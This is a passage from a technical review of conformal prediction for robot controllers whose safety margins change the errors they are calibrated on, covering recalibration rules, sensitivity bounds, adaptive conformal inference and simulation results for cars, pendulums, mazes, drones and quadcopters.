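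For L_MPC, Binny and Dixit argue that the planner's solution changes continuously, at least locally, if its cost is strongly convex and its constraints vary smoothly. Continuity alone does not guarantee that a finite constant exists or that it is small enough to make the product less than 1, and they report no estimate for their simulations. Requiring a minimum distance from another car also makes the set of permitted paths non-convex, since the planner can pass on the left or the right. A slightly larger margin may make a few runs switch sides.

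W₁ may still vary smoothly with the margin because a few large changes have little effect on an average, but the largest movement of any run does not vary smoothly. The first assumption is therefore easier to defend if the distance is the largest movement, and the second if it is the average, but the theorem requires the same distance for both. The loop gain κ avoids this mismatch because it directly limits the change in every run's score, although a single run that switches sides can violate that limit.

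A planner that switches abruptly may not have a fixed point. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0. Similarly, a controller could have Q(r) = 3 for margins below 2 and Q(r) = 1 for all others. Naive recalibration would then alternate between 3 and 1, even though every margin of 2 or more passes the test.

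### Simulations with two and three agents

Binny and Dixit tested their method on simulated vehicles that start on a circle and have to cross it. A neural network predicts the other vehicles' positions up to ten steps ahead, with a separate margin for each step. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle uses conformal margins, and at most 15 per cent of runs should break the bound at any given step. In the three-vehicle test, all three use them, and the limit is 10 per cent.

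The experiment compared four methods. The first uses no margin. The second calibrates once, using 1,000 runs collected without a margin. The third recalibrates over four rounds of 250 runs each, and the fourth also retrains the predictor in every round. A run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Method | Two agents: collisions / bound broken / success | Three agents: collisions / bound broken / success |
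|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0% / – / 57.0% | 35.2% / – / 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.0% / 0.3% / 90.5% | 2.3% / 40.4% / 88.5% |
| Recalibrated | 0.5% / 12.4% / 96.5% | 1.0% / 11.0% / 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 1.5% / 4.1% / 97.0% | 0.0% / 7.1% / 97.0% |

Calibrating only once made the margin far too large with two agents, which caused detours and deadlocks, and far too small with three. Recalibration brought the error rate close to the target in both cases. The 11.0 per cent error rate with three agents is slightly above the limit, but sampling error could explain the excess, because 250 runs at that rank guarantee only about 85 per cent coverage with 99 per cent confidence.

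The evidence on success rates is less clear. Binny and Dixit report an improvement of up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods. This matches the relative increase with three agents, where success rose 8.5 percentage points, from 88.5 to 97.0 per cent, but the method that achieved it also retrained the predictor. Recalibration alone succeeded slightly less often than calibrating once.

The individual rounds resemble the invented examples. With two agents and recalibration alone, the share of runs that broke the bound was 0.2, 16.6, 12.3 and 12.4 per cent in rounds 1 to 4. The margin was too large in round 1, too small in round 2 and sufficient after that. Q = 3 − 0.5r produces the same pattern when started from zero. With three agents and retraining, the shares were 71.3, 26.8, 12.3 and 7.1 per cent, so only the fourth round met the target.

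Binny and Dixit ran the algorithm past its stopping point with three agents and recalibration alone, and the margins began to change again. They conclude that this fixed point is unstable. The margins oscillated most with the least smoothing. A fixed point cannot be unstable if the product of constants is below 1, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions fails in their simulation.

### How much data each round needs

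For 90 per cent coverage with 90 per cent confidence, the Hoeffding formula requires 116 runs, but an exact calculation requires only 22. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the condition (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, although with 22 runs the margin is the largest of the 22 scores.

These figures are for one round. If each of ten rounds has a 90 per cent chance of producing a valid quantile, all ten are valid only 35 per cent of the time. To be 90 per cent sure of all ten, the engineer can set δ to 0.01 in each round, which raises the minimum to 44 runs per round (440 in total) with the exact calculation and 231 (2,310 in total) with Hoeffding's. Each quantile still applies only to the controller whose runs were used to compute it.

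Feedback also magnifies estimation errors. If Q(r) = a + Lr, the fixed point is a/(1 − L), so an error in a is multiplied by 1/(1 − L) at the fixed point. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the accuracy available without feedback takes 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is four times as much for L = 0.5 and a hundred times as much for L = 0.9. If L is negative, feedback reduces the error.

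Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, prove that this factor is unavoidable in the worst case for performative prediction. Their constant L bounds how far the data distribution moves, in total variation distance, per unit change in the predictor. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and a useful prediction set in every such environment. If L is below 1 and the engineer calibrates a predictor at distance d from the stable one, coverage at the stable distribution is at least 1 − α − Ld.

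In their simulations with normally distributed outcomes, bringing the loss of coverage below two percentage points took roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97 samples, or about 200 for L = 0 and 1,300 for L = 0.7. The results apply to control only by analogy, because the data in their model react to the predictor and not to the conformal threshold, which causes the reaction in a controller.

### The risk of collecting the data

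Every round requires running a controller that nobody has yet certified. In Binny and Dixit's two-agent simulation, 42.5 per cent of test runs collided in round 0, when the margin was zero, and 6.5 per cent did in round 2. If the calibration runs collided at the same rates as the test runs, the four sets of 250 would have included about 129 collisions. Collisions are harmless in a simulator, but they would make the method unacceptable with real cars.

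Starting with a large margin is safer if large margins pass the test. But naive recalibration can lose this advantage in a single round. For example, if Q = 3 − 0.5r, it cuts the margin from 4 to 1. Lowering the margin gradually avoids such jumps.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, turn gradual lowering into a method with a guarantee for every round. It starts from a threshold λ_safe at which the loss is zero and lowers the threshold only as far as

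average loss on current data + c + τ × (decrease in the threshold) ≤ α

allows. The first term evaluates the lower threshold on data collected under the current one, c allows for sampling error, and the last term allows for the reaction of the data to the change. The method stops when the permitted decrease becomes too small to be worth another round.

Suppose α = 0.1, c = 0.02 and τ = 0.1 per unit of threshold. The engineer may lower the threshold by 0.4 if the average loss at the new value, measured on the current data, is at most 0.04, because 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss is then at most α at every threshold deployed. If the method has made at least one update, the expected loss at the last threshold is also within a chosen tolerance of α, so that threshold is not needlessly conservative.

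The guarantee requires τ to be at least as large as the true sensitivity of the loss distribution to the threshold. This sensitivity is usually unknown, so Li and colleagues suggest choosing τ from knowledge of the problem. They tested the method on credit applications, where simulated applicants changed their data in response to the threshold. With 2,000 applicants per round and a limit of 0.3 on the expected loss, the method kept the loss within the limit when τ was large enough, and also for some values smaller than the guarantee requires.

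A limit of 0.1 would leave less room for sampling error. With 2,000 runs per round and δ = 0.1 divided among up to 100 rounds, Hoeffding's inequality gives c ≈ 0.044, which is almost half the limit. Li and colleagues use sharper inequalities, but c still has to hold for distributions that no one has observed yet.

For a controller, the threshold would be the margin, and the loss would be 1 if a run's score exceeds the margin and 0 otherwise. The theorem assumes a continuous loss, so the engineer would have to smooth this jump slightly. It also requires a starting margin that is known to be safe, which is harder to satisfy because a very large margin may leave the controller without any permitted input, and in the one-dimensional example it makes the errors worse.

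## How can a guarantee be carried over to the next controller before it runs?

A bound from recalibration applies only to the controller that produced the data. The guarantee carries over to the next controller if the engineer knows how much switching controllers can increase the errors and adds that amount to the bound.

### Adding the largest possible increase

This correction comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that people do not notice, yet the classifier's errors grow and conformal bounds computed from clean images fail. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, let s be the score of a new image before the attack and s̃ its score afterwards. If no attack can raise a score by more than M, then

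s̃ ≤ s + M,

and q + M is a valid bound on s̃, where q is the ordinary conformal quantile. The proof is short. Whenever s ≤ q, it follows that s̃ ≤ q + M, and s ≤ q has probability at least 1 − α because the clean image is exchangeable with the calibration images.

The same reasoning limits how far coverage can fall if the engineer leaves M out. Suppose the 100 calibration scores are 0.01, 0.02, …, 1.00 and α = 0.1, so q = 0.91. If M = 0.2, the uncorrected bound still covers every attacked image whose clean score was at most 0.71. Coverage is therefore at least 71/101, or about 70 per cent. Adding M raises the bound to 1.11 and restores the 90 per cent guarantee.

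With a target of 90 per cent, ordinary conformal prediction covered 27, 29 and 38 per cent of attacked images in three standard collections. The method of Gendler and colleagues covered slightly more than 90 per cent in all three.

### A change of controller in the role of the attack

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues applied this correction to planning among pedestrians in 2025 and extended it to controllers with barrier and Lyapunov functions in 2026. In both cases, the "attack" is the switch from margin r_j to margin r_(j+1).

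An image altered by an attacker can be compared with its clean original, but runs under a new controller start from new states and have no original. The proof therefore compares two hypothetical runs from the same starting state x₀, one under each controller. It assumes that, from every starting state, the new controller's score is at most M higher than the old one's.

1. The score under the old controller is an independent draw from the same distribution as the calibration scores, so it is at most q_j with probability at least 1 − α.
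2. The score under the new controller, from the same x₀, is then at most q_j + M.
3. The next real run starts somewhere else, but its starting state comes from the same distribution as x₀. Its score therefore has the same distribution as the imaginary one.

The two runs are imaginary and don't have to be carried out. In the pedestrian setting, they also share the random noise that represents the pedestrian's intentions.

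This argument accounts for both the change in distribution and the dependence on the calibration data. M may depend on those data, and it must, because q_j helps determine the next controller. Once the data are fixed, q_j, M and the next controller are all constants. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore state the guarantee in its calibration-conditional form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, any margin r_(j+1) ≥ q_j + M covers at least 1 − α of the next controller's runs. The quantile q_j uses the strict rank from Hoeffding's inequality.

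The assumption about every starting state is stronger than necessary. The margin would still be valid if the true quantile of the scores rose by at most M, even if the errors were much larger in a few runs where the car suddenly passed on the other side of an obstacle.

### How much can a new margin change the errors?

The margin affects the errors in two stages, each with its own constant. It first changes the inputs the controller chooses, and the new inputs then change the path and the model error along it.

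L_U is the most the input can change, in any state, per unit change in the margin r. For a robot whose modelled velocity equals its input and that has to avoid a single obstacle, L_U is 1, because raising r by one unit moves the edge of the permitted inputs by one unit. With several obstacles, L_U can be larger. The general proof in the 2026 paper assumes that an active constraint always affects the solution. This assumption fails in states where the nominal input only just satisfies the constraint, but the failure is harmless when there is only one constraint.

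**From the input to the error.** Let d be the largest difference, over all states in the region of interest, between the inputs that the two controllers choose. Both imaginary runs start at x₀, so the gap between their paths is zero at first. After that, the gap Δ grows at a rate of at most

Λ‖Δ‖ + L_u d, where Λ = L_x + L_u L_π.

L_x and L_u limit how fast the true dynamics change with the state and the input, and L_π limits how fast the controller's input changes with the state. The second term is the push from the two controllers' different inputs. The first term is there because an existing gap can widen by itself, as the two runs are now in different states. Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about quantities whose growth rate depends on their size, then gives

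‖Δ(t)‖ ≤ (L_u/Λ)(e^(Λt) − 1) d.

The model error changes with the gap and with the input. If L_(ε,x) and L_(ε,u) limit these two effects, the score changes by at most β_T d, where

β_T = L_(ε,u) + (L_(ε,x) + L_(ε,u) L_π)(L_u/Λ)(e^(ΛT) − 1).

Multiplying the constants of the two stages gives the loop gain, κ = β_T L_U.

The formula has two weaknesses. It requires limits on how fast the true dynamics can change, but the dynamics are unknown, and conformal prediction was attractive because it didn't require such knowledge. Its value also grows exponentially with the run length T. Part of this growth is an artefact, because the formula uses only the size of L_π and so gives the same value for a controller that pulls the two paths back together as for one with the same L_π that drives them apart.

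The bound quickly becomes useless in the 2025 simulations of a car and a pedestrian. The discrete-time version of the formula accounts for the car's displacement and then the pedestrian's reaction to it. If the car and pedestrian always stay at least 0.8 apart, the published settings give β_T = 0.1T × (1.076^T − 1) for T time steps.

| Time steps | β_T |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 13 |
| 50 (as in the study) | 190 |
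| 100 | 15,500 |

Without a minimum distance, no finite value exists, because the simulated pedestrian's push changes direction abruptly when the car passes through the pedestrian's position. A larger margin also forces the car to move farther from the pedestrian's predicted path. Over 50 steps, this requires changing the input by at least 0.2 per unit of margin, so κ would be at least 38.

### Choosing the next margin

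The next margin r must satisfy r ≥ q_j + M, but M depends on the next controller, which depends on r. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve this circular dependency in two ways.

The implicit rule looks for the smallest r that satisfies

r ≥ q_j + β_T ‖π_r − π_(r_j)‖,

where the last factor is the largest difference between the two controllers' inputs. A computer can search for r by bisection, but for every candidate it has to work out what the controller with that margin would do. This was too expensive for the 2025 study with several quadcopters.

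The closed-form rule replaces the last term by its upper limit, κ|r − r_j|. If q_j is at most r_j, the margin can come down. Setting r = q_j + κ(r_j − r) and solving for r gives

r_(j+1) = (q_j + κ r_j)/(1 + κ).

If q_j is larger than r_j, the margin has to rise, and solving r = q_j + κ(r − r_j) gives

r_(j+1) = (q_j − κ r_j)/(1 − κ).

When the margin decreases, its new value lies between the quantile and the old margin. When it increases, its new value lies above the quantile, because the increase may itself raise the errors.

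In the earlier example, Q = 3 − 0.5r, naive recalibration cut the margin from 4 to 1, but 2.5 was then needed. With κ = 0.5, the closed-form rule sets the margin to (1 + 0.5 × 4)/1.5 = 2, which is exactly enough. The table compares the two rules on this example and on Q = 1 + 0.5r, using exact quantiles.

| True quantile and current margin | Naive rule: next margin (needed) | Closed-form rule: next margin (needed) |
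|---|---|---|
| Q = 3 − 0.5r, r = 4 | 1 (2.5) | 2 (2) |
| Q = 1 + 0.5r, r = 0 | 1 (1.5) | 2 (2) |
| Q = 1 + 0.5r, r = 4 | 3 (2.5) | 3.33 (2.67) |
| Q = 3 − 0.5r, r = 0 | 3 (1.5) | 6 (0) |

The naive margin is too small in the first two cases. It is large enough in the other two, where the closed-form rule is needlessly cautious. The rule does not depend on whether errors rise or fall with the margin, so it must allow for the worse case.

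It also depends on κ being large enough. With κ = 0.3 in the first row, the rule would set the margin to 1.69, but 2.15 is needed.

### Three different conditions on κ

Coverage in the next round requires a valid M and fresh, independent runs whose starting states come from the same distribution, but κ need not be small. Safety also requires that the controller can find a permitted input, or the planner a permitted plan, at the new margin. A large jump, such as the one from 0 to 6 in the table, may make this impossible.

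Raising the margin with the closed form requires κ < 1. If κ is 1 or more, every increase in the margin could raise the errors by at least as much, so the rule cannot find a large enough margin. In the one-dimensional example where coverage fell to zero, the error at the edge of the safe set is twice the margin, so κ is at least 2 and the rule has no solution. Lowering the margin works for any κ, since the first formula never divides by zero or changes sign, but it is slow when κ is large. With κ = 38, each round closes only 1/39 of the gap between the margin and the quantile.

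Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, apart from an error in estimating the quantile, each round multiplies the margin's distance to the fixed point r* by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ < 1/3. In that case, if the estimation error never exceeds C, the margin eventually stays within C/(1 − 3κ) of r*, which is 10C for κ = 0.3. The margin converges to r* only if the estimation error shrinks to zero, which requires more and more runs per round and gradually relaxing the strict rank.

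The last row of the table shows the worst case for κ = 0.5, where the distance to r* = 2 doubles from 2 to 4. But the next update takes the margin from 6 straight to 2. In general, with exact quantiles, every margin that the rule produces is large enough for its own controller, and for κ < 1 this means that it is at least r*. From then on the rule only lowers the margin, and each step multiplies the distance by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ < 1. The condition κ < 1/3 is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The same reasoning with estimation errors of up to C keeps the margin within C(1 + κ)/(1 − κ)² of r* in the long run, or about 2.7C for κ = 0.3. (This argument is a derivation from the update rule, not a published theorem.)

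| Result | Condition on κ |
|---|---|
| Coverage in the next round | None, if M is valid |
| Closed form for lowering the margin | None, if κ is a valid limit |
| Closed form for raising the margin | κ < 1 |
| Convergence, as published | κ < 1/3 |

The planning method starts from a margin already known to be safe, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any permitted plan. The barrier-function method can start from any margin. This difference matters only for the first round, because the proof for each later round uses only data from the round before.

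Without the assumption, the first round may be dangerous. In the maze study, the starting margin came from runs with no margin, and about 74 per cent of such runs left the safe set.

### Pendulum and maze

All the tests were simulations. For the pendulum and the maze, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compared the closed-form rule with no margin, a margin calibrated only once, and naive recalibration. Each round used 200 calibration runs and a coverage target of 90 per cent. The pendulum study ran for 10 rounds with κ = 0.8 and 100 test runs per round, and the maze study ran for 20 rounds with κ = 0.3 and 500 test runs per round. The table gives the results of the last round.

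| Rule | Pendulum: margin / coverage / stable runs | Maze: margin / coverage / safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 / 0% / 36% | 0 / 0% / 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 0.5271 / 98% / 100% | 2.246 / 66.8% / 100% |
| Naive recalibration | 0.5272 / 99% / 100% | 2.336 / 87.2% / 100% |
| Closed-form rule | 0.5282 / 100% / 100% | 2.380 / 99.8% / 100% |

The pendulum experiment hardly tests the correction, because its three margins differ by about 0.2 per cent and their coverage by one or two runs out of 100. The closed-form rule started from a margin of 2 and reached 0.528 after nine updates with κ = 0.8, just as it would have if the quantile had stayed at 0.527 throughout. The margin therefore seems to have had almost no effect on the pendulum's errors, and naive recalibration is good enough in such a system.

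The maze is a better test because its model error depends on how close the robot comes to the obstacles and how fast it moves. Whirls around the 17 obstacles turn the robot's motion by 10 to 32 degrees. The closed-form rule reduced the margin from 2.75 to about 2.38 within two rounds and kept coverage above the target throughout, while coverage under the other two rules ended below the target. A margin only 6 per cent larger raised coverage from 66.8 to 99.8 per cent, so the scores must lie close together.

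But the correction M explains little of the difference in the last round. Once the margin stops changing, M is close to zero and the closed-form rule sets r = q_j, as naive recalibration does. The high coverage comes mostly from the strict rank. With 200 runs and δ = 0.05, q_j is the 198th score, which covers 98.5 per cent of runs on average without any correction. Naive recalibration with the same rank and a settled margin should have done equally well, so either its margin was still changing or it used a lower rank. If it used an ordinary 90 per cent quantile, its coverage of 87.2 per cent would be unsurprising.

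All three rules that used a margin kept every maze run safe, so the study gives no evidence that the correction prevents collisions. It does show that a margin of roughly the right size is useful.

### The car and the pedestrian

The strongest evidence for the correction comes from the pedestrian simulation in the 2025 paper, where errors grow as the margin shrinks. The car must stay at least 0.8 away from the pedestrian for 50 time steps. It plans all its inputs before the run and does not react to the pedestrian. Each round used 1,000 runs, with a coverage target of 90 per cent and δ = 0.05.

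Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compared five rules without retraining the predictor. The implicit and closed-form rules started from the largest permitted margin, lowered it to about 0.78 and kept both coverage and safety at the target. Naive recalibration immediately set the margin to the measured quantile. Its coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered once the margin had settled. The two rules that kept their first quantile never recovered. The correction therefore mattered during the transition, as the theory predicts.

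In round 3, the implicit rule had a larger margin than the closed-form rule (0.80 versus 0.78). If κ is valid, the implicit margin cannot exceed the closed-form margin when both start from the same data. By round 3, though, the two rules had different controllers and different data, so the comparison does not show that κ was too small.

A smaller margin also lowered the objective value of the car's plans. With an exact planner, reducing the margin can never raise this value, because every plan that satisfies a large margin also satisfies a smaller one.

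### The quadcopters

The 2025 paper also tested one quadcopter flying among five others. The first margin was 8 metres and the first quantile about 1.31 metres. With κ = 0.6, the next margin was

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres,

where naive recalibration would have gone to 1.31 at once. After five updates the margin was about 1.02 metres. The quadcopter's score for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, the best of the four rules in the test, and coverage stayed above 90 per cent.

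No run had a collision under any of the rules. Naive recalibration, which had lost coverage with the pedestrian, kept it here because the other quadcopters barely reacted when the margin changed. The study shows that the cautious rule can still reach a small and efficient margin, but not that caution was necessary.

The margin in this study was the largest of five quantiles, one for each of the other quadcopters. This guarantees 90 per cent coverage for each of them, but only 50 per cent for all five at once. Scoring each run by its largest error over all five would guarantee 90 per cent for all five at once. Each quantile was the 198th of 200 scores, which is stricter than 90 per cent coverage requires and probably made up the difference.

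In the 2026 paper, a single quadcopter had to fly through a corridor between columns with a radius of 2 metres. Each round used 300 runs, κ was again 0.6 and the first margin was 2. With that margin, the quadcopter tried to fly around the whole course. A margin of 0.671, calibrated once from those runs, let it enter the corridor, but it got stuck between the columns. The closed-form rule kept lowering the margin until the quadcopter could pass safely.

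Here the model's errors grow with the margin. A larger margin makes the quadcopter brake and turn abruptly in front of forbidden areas, and the model is least accurate during such manoeuvres.

The same study shows when a fixed κ fails. Without a margin, the quadcopter hit the columns, and the error quantile rose to about 250 because the model does not include collisions. Between margins of 0 and 0.671, the quantile changed by more than 350 per unit of margin on average. A κ of 0.6 can be valid only for margins that prevent collisions, so the engineer must know a lower limit for the margin before applying the rule.

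### Where κ comes from

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues list κ among their experimental settings, with values far smaller than the formula gives. In the maze, the nominal controller alone makes Λ at least about 0.6, so e^(ΛT) is roughly 1,300 over a 12-second run, and the formula gives a κ above 100 rather than the listed 0.3. In the pedestrian study, the formula gives a κ of at least 38. With that value, the margin would have kept more than 90 per cent of its initial distance from the quantile after three updates, but in the experiment it had nearly settled by then.

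The formula gives only an upper limit, so the true sensitivity may well be as small as the chosen values. But the guarantee depends on this, and high coverage in a simulation does not prove it. Even if κ is not valid, coverage can be high because the strict rank leaves a margin or because the controller's errors happen to move in a favourable direction.

Both papers suggest estimating the constants from data instead. The engineer tries several margins and uses the steepest change between any two of them as the estimate. If this estimate is a true upper limit with probability at least 1 − δ_β, the confidence in the margin falls from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − δ_β, or from 95 to 90 per cent when δ = δ_β = 0.05.

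This estimate of κ tends to be too low, because the steepest change in a sample can't exceed the steepest change that exists. Turning the estimate into a certified limit requires further assumptions about how densely the data cover the range of margins. It also requires data from controllers with different margins, including some that nobody has certified. With those data, the engineer could instead compute a conformal quantile for each margin and keep a margin that passes the margin test, without needing κ. Estimating κ is more useful when the sensitivity can come from a simulator and only the calibration runs have to be real, but the simulated system must react at least as strongly as the real one.

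Researchers working on image classifiers had the same difficulty with M. A neural network's score can change very quickly with the image, so Gendler and colleagues averaged the score over many copies of the image with random noise of standard deviation σ. They then rescaled the average so that an attack of size a can change it by at most M = a/σ. The exact average is impossible to compute, so they estimated it from 256 noisy copies, or 64 for the largest images, but did not account for the sampling error.

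*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) pointed out that this omission invalidates the guarantee, even though the method had worked well in tests. Their repair uses the sample average as the score and adds an allowance from Hoeffding's inequality. With 256 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, the allowance is about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it enters the bound twice. This made the guarantee sound, but the basic method returned uninformative prediction sets, including some that contained every possible label. Yan and colleagues needed two further techniques to make the sets useful again, one that transforms the scores and one that retrains the classifier. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that transforming the scores is not guaranteed to shrink the sets on average, and that its success often depends on how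 well a separate sample represents the calibration data.

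## What can be guaranteed when the shift is unknown or only bounded?

Likelihood-ratio weights require the action probabilities of both controllers, and sensitivity-based margins require a limit κ that engineers can rarely prove. An engineer who has neither can still adjust the margin as errors occur, assume a limit on how far the scores shift, or calibrate for every policy at once.

### Adjusting the margin after every error

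Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, treat the failure rate itself as something to tune. At step t, the margin is the 1 − α_t quantile of past scores. Afterwards, err_t is 1 if the new score exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 if it did not, and the method sets

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which enlarges the next margin. Each hit raises α_t by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

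The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these changes. If N of the first T steps are misses, then α_(T+1) = α₁ + γ(αT − N), and therefore

N = αT + (α₁ − α_(T+1))/γ.

The last term stays bounded because α_t does. When α_t is negative, the method uses an infinite margin, so the next step cannot be a miss and α_t rises. It therefore never falls below −γ. Starting from α₁ = 0.1, the number of misses is at most 0.1T + 21, so any excess in the miss rate over 10 per cent shrinks to zero as T grows. A similar argument limits how far the miss rate can fall below 10 per cent.

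This proof holds under feedback because it uses no probability, only arithmetic on a record of hits and misses. The misses can come from a new controller, a reacting pedestrian or an opponent who knows the margin. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, prediction sets for Fannie Mae's volatility lost coverage when the failure rate was fixed but not when it was adapted.

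The proof relies on being able to set an infinite margin, which no controller can use. In the one-dimensional example where coverage fell to zero, a larger margin produced a larger error, so the misses would continue at any large finite margin. The method also requires checking after each step whether the error stayed within the margin.

### How a correct average can miss every dangerous moment

A variant called quantile tracking adjusts the margin r directly:

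r_(t+1) = r_t + η(err_t − α).

Suppose a robot drives laps of 20 steps. The model error is 0.2 in open space and 1 during the two steps it takes to pass through a doorway. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the margin by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005.

If the robot reaches the doorway with a margin of 0.30, it misses twice and leaves with 0.39. The next 18 steps are hits, which bring the margin back to 0.30 before the robot reaches the doorway again, and the pattern repeats every lap. Coverage is exactly 90 per cent over all steps but zero in the doorway, the only place where the robot needs the margin. Starting from a different margin does not help, because the margin can settle only when the robot misses twice per lap, and the two largest errors are always in the doorway. If each lap counted as one trajectory, coverage would be zero, because every lap contains a miss.

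The engineer can avoid this by updating once per run and scoring each run by its largest error. With γ = 0.05, adaptive conformal inference then allows at most 0.1T + 3 misses in T runs, or 13 in the first 100, however the controller changes. But three misses at the start would make α_t negative, and the next seven runs would need an infinite margin, so the robot would have to stand still for them, if it can do so safely. The guarantee also doesn't bound the probability of a miss in any particular run, so all 13 misses could fall on days when the robot works among children.

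According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), when the shift is arbitrary and unknown, the guarantee weakens to coverage on average over the data stream.

### Adaptive margins on robots

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the method in a model predictive controller. It allows the other agents' motion to depend on the robot's path, which a bound calibrated in advance could not handle. The controller can check a prediction made six steps ahead only six steps later, so the method keeps a separate failure rate for each prediction distance and updates it with these delayed errors.

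Their safety theorem uses only the one-step predictions. If the planner finds a solution at every step, the probability of satisfying the safety constraint, averaged over T steps, is at least

1 − δ − (δ₀ + γ)/(Tγ),

where δ is the permitted failure rate and δ₀ its starting value. The last term matters for short flights. For 40 steps, or two seconds at their planner's rate of 20 updates per second, and δ = δ₀ = 0.05, the guarantee is 91.5 per cent with γ = 0.13 but only 67.5 per cent with γ = 0.005.

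One experiment simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 throws per setting, and ran ten learning rates in parallel, from 0.0008 to 0.13.

| | Adaptive margin | Bootstrap margin | Kalman filter margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner found a solution (δ = 0.025 / 0.05) | 83.8% / 80.9% | 87.4% / 90.3% | 97.1% / 97.6% |
| Avoided the frisbee, if it found one | 99.2% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
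| Average closest distance | 2.91 / 2.74 | 14.2 / 4.97 | 5.27 / 4.25 |

The adaptive margin let the drone pass much closer to the frisbee, but it left the planner without a solution in nearly one throw in five. Dixit and colleagues trace this to sudden jumps in the margin when the learning rate is too high. The theorem does not apply to those throws. The experiment tests adaptation to a poor prediction model, not feedback, because a frisbee does not react to the drone. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same adaptive predictor to build shields, which block unsafe actions while the robot plans.

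In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) feed the tracked quantile to the policy. Their simulated car forecasts how close it will come to other vehicles. When the forecast plus the quantile exceeds a threshold, the car switches from a fast policy to a cautious one. They trained both policies and the predictor at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, then allowed speeds of up to 40. Each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds.

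| Policy (speeds up to 40 m/s) | Average duration | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 19.4 s | 35.1 m/s |
| Learned policy that receives the quantile | 25.0 s | 32.1 m/s |
| Switching policy | 37.8 s | 23.9 m/s |

Much of the improvement came from driving slowly, though the switching policy also drove faster than the other uncertainty methods at the same collision rate. The learned policy made little use of the quantile. Huang and colleagues suspect that it encountered only small quantiles in training and never learned to respond to large ones.

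They prove a bound for every window of W steps. If scores lie between 0 and B, the miss rate in the window is at most α + (B + η)/(ηW). With η equal to a tenth of B, the second term is 11/W. They also ran the method on a four-legged robot at ten steps per second and checked coverage over four-second windows. With α = 0.2, the bound on the miss rate for such a window is 47.5 per cent, so the guaranteed coverage is only 52.5 per cent. Average coverage over the runs they plotted was above 80 per cent. In both experiments, the guarantee applies only to the forecast, so a car can predict a collision correctly and still crash. The average of 37.8 seconds means that some runs ended early.

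*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that learns from a human expert and sees the correct action only when the expert steps in. The method updates the robot's margin only when there is feedback, and divides the step size by p_t, the probability of receiving it. The expected change in the margin is then the same as if the robot saw every correct action, but a robot that happens to receive no feedback keeps its old margin, however many mistakes it makes.

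Their method, ConformalDAgger, asks the expert for help when the margin is large. In a simulated task, the expert changed where the robot should put a cup. The share of the episode in which the expert intervened rose at once from about 20 to 60 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for EnsembleDAgger, which measures disagreement among several learned policies. The miss rate peaked at 0.4 instead of 1.0. When the robot's starting position changed instead, a shift closer to the one a new controller causes, ConformalDAgger did about as well as the older methods. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is asymptotic, while real deployments are finite.

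### Assuming a limit on the shift

A guarantee for the next run is possible if the engineer knows roughly how far the scores can shift. Suppose the old scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the new controller adds 0.05 to each. The old and new distributions share 95 per cent of their probability, so their total variation distance is 0.05. With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.1, the margin is the 90th smallest score, which averages 0.90. On average, it covers 90 per cent of runs under the old controller and 85 per cent under the new one, a drop exactly equal to the total variation distance.

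If the new run is independent of the calibration data, coverage can fall by no more than the total variation distance, as with errors in estimated weights. The more general theorem in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, which also underlies the fixed weights discussed earlier, gives a looser bound here. For independent data at distance d, it bounds the effect of swapping an old score with the new one by 2d − d², which is 0.0975 when d = 0.05. With equal weights, this guarantees coverage of only 80.3 per cent. But the theorem also covers dependent data and data that drift by a different amount at each point.

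The distance between scores can be small even when the distance between runs is as large as possible. Two deterministic controllers that never apply the same input never produce the same run, so the distance between their runs is 1 and likelihood ratios are useless. In the example, the distance between their scores is still 0.05.

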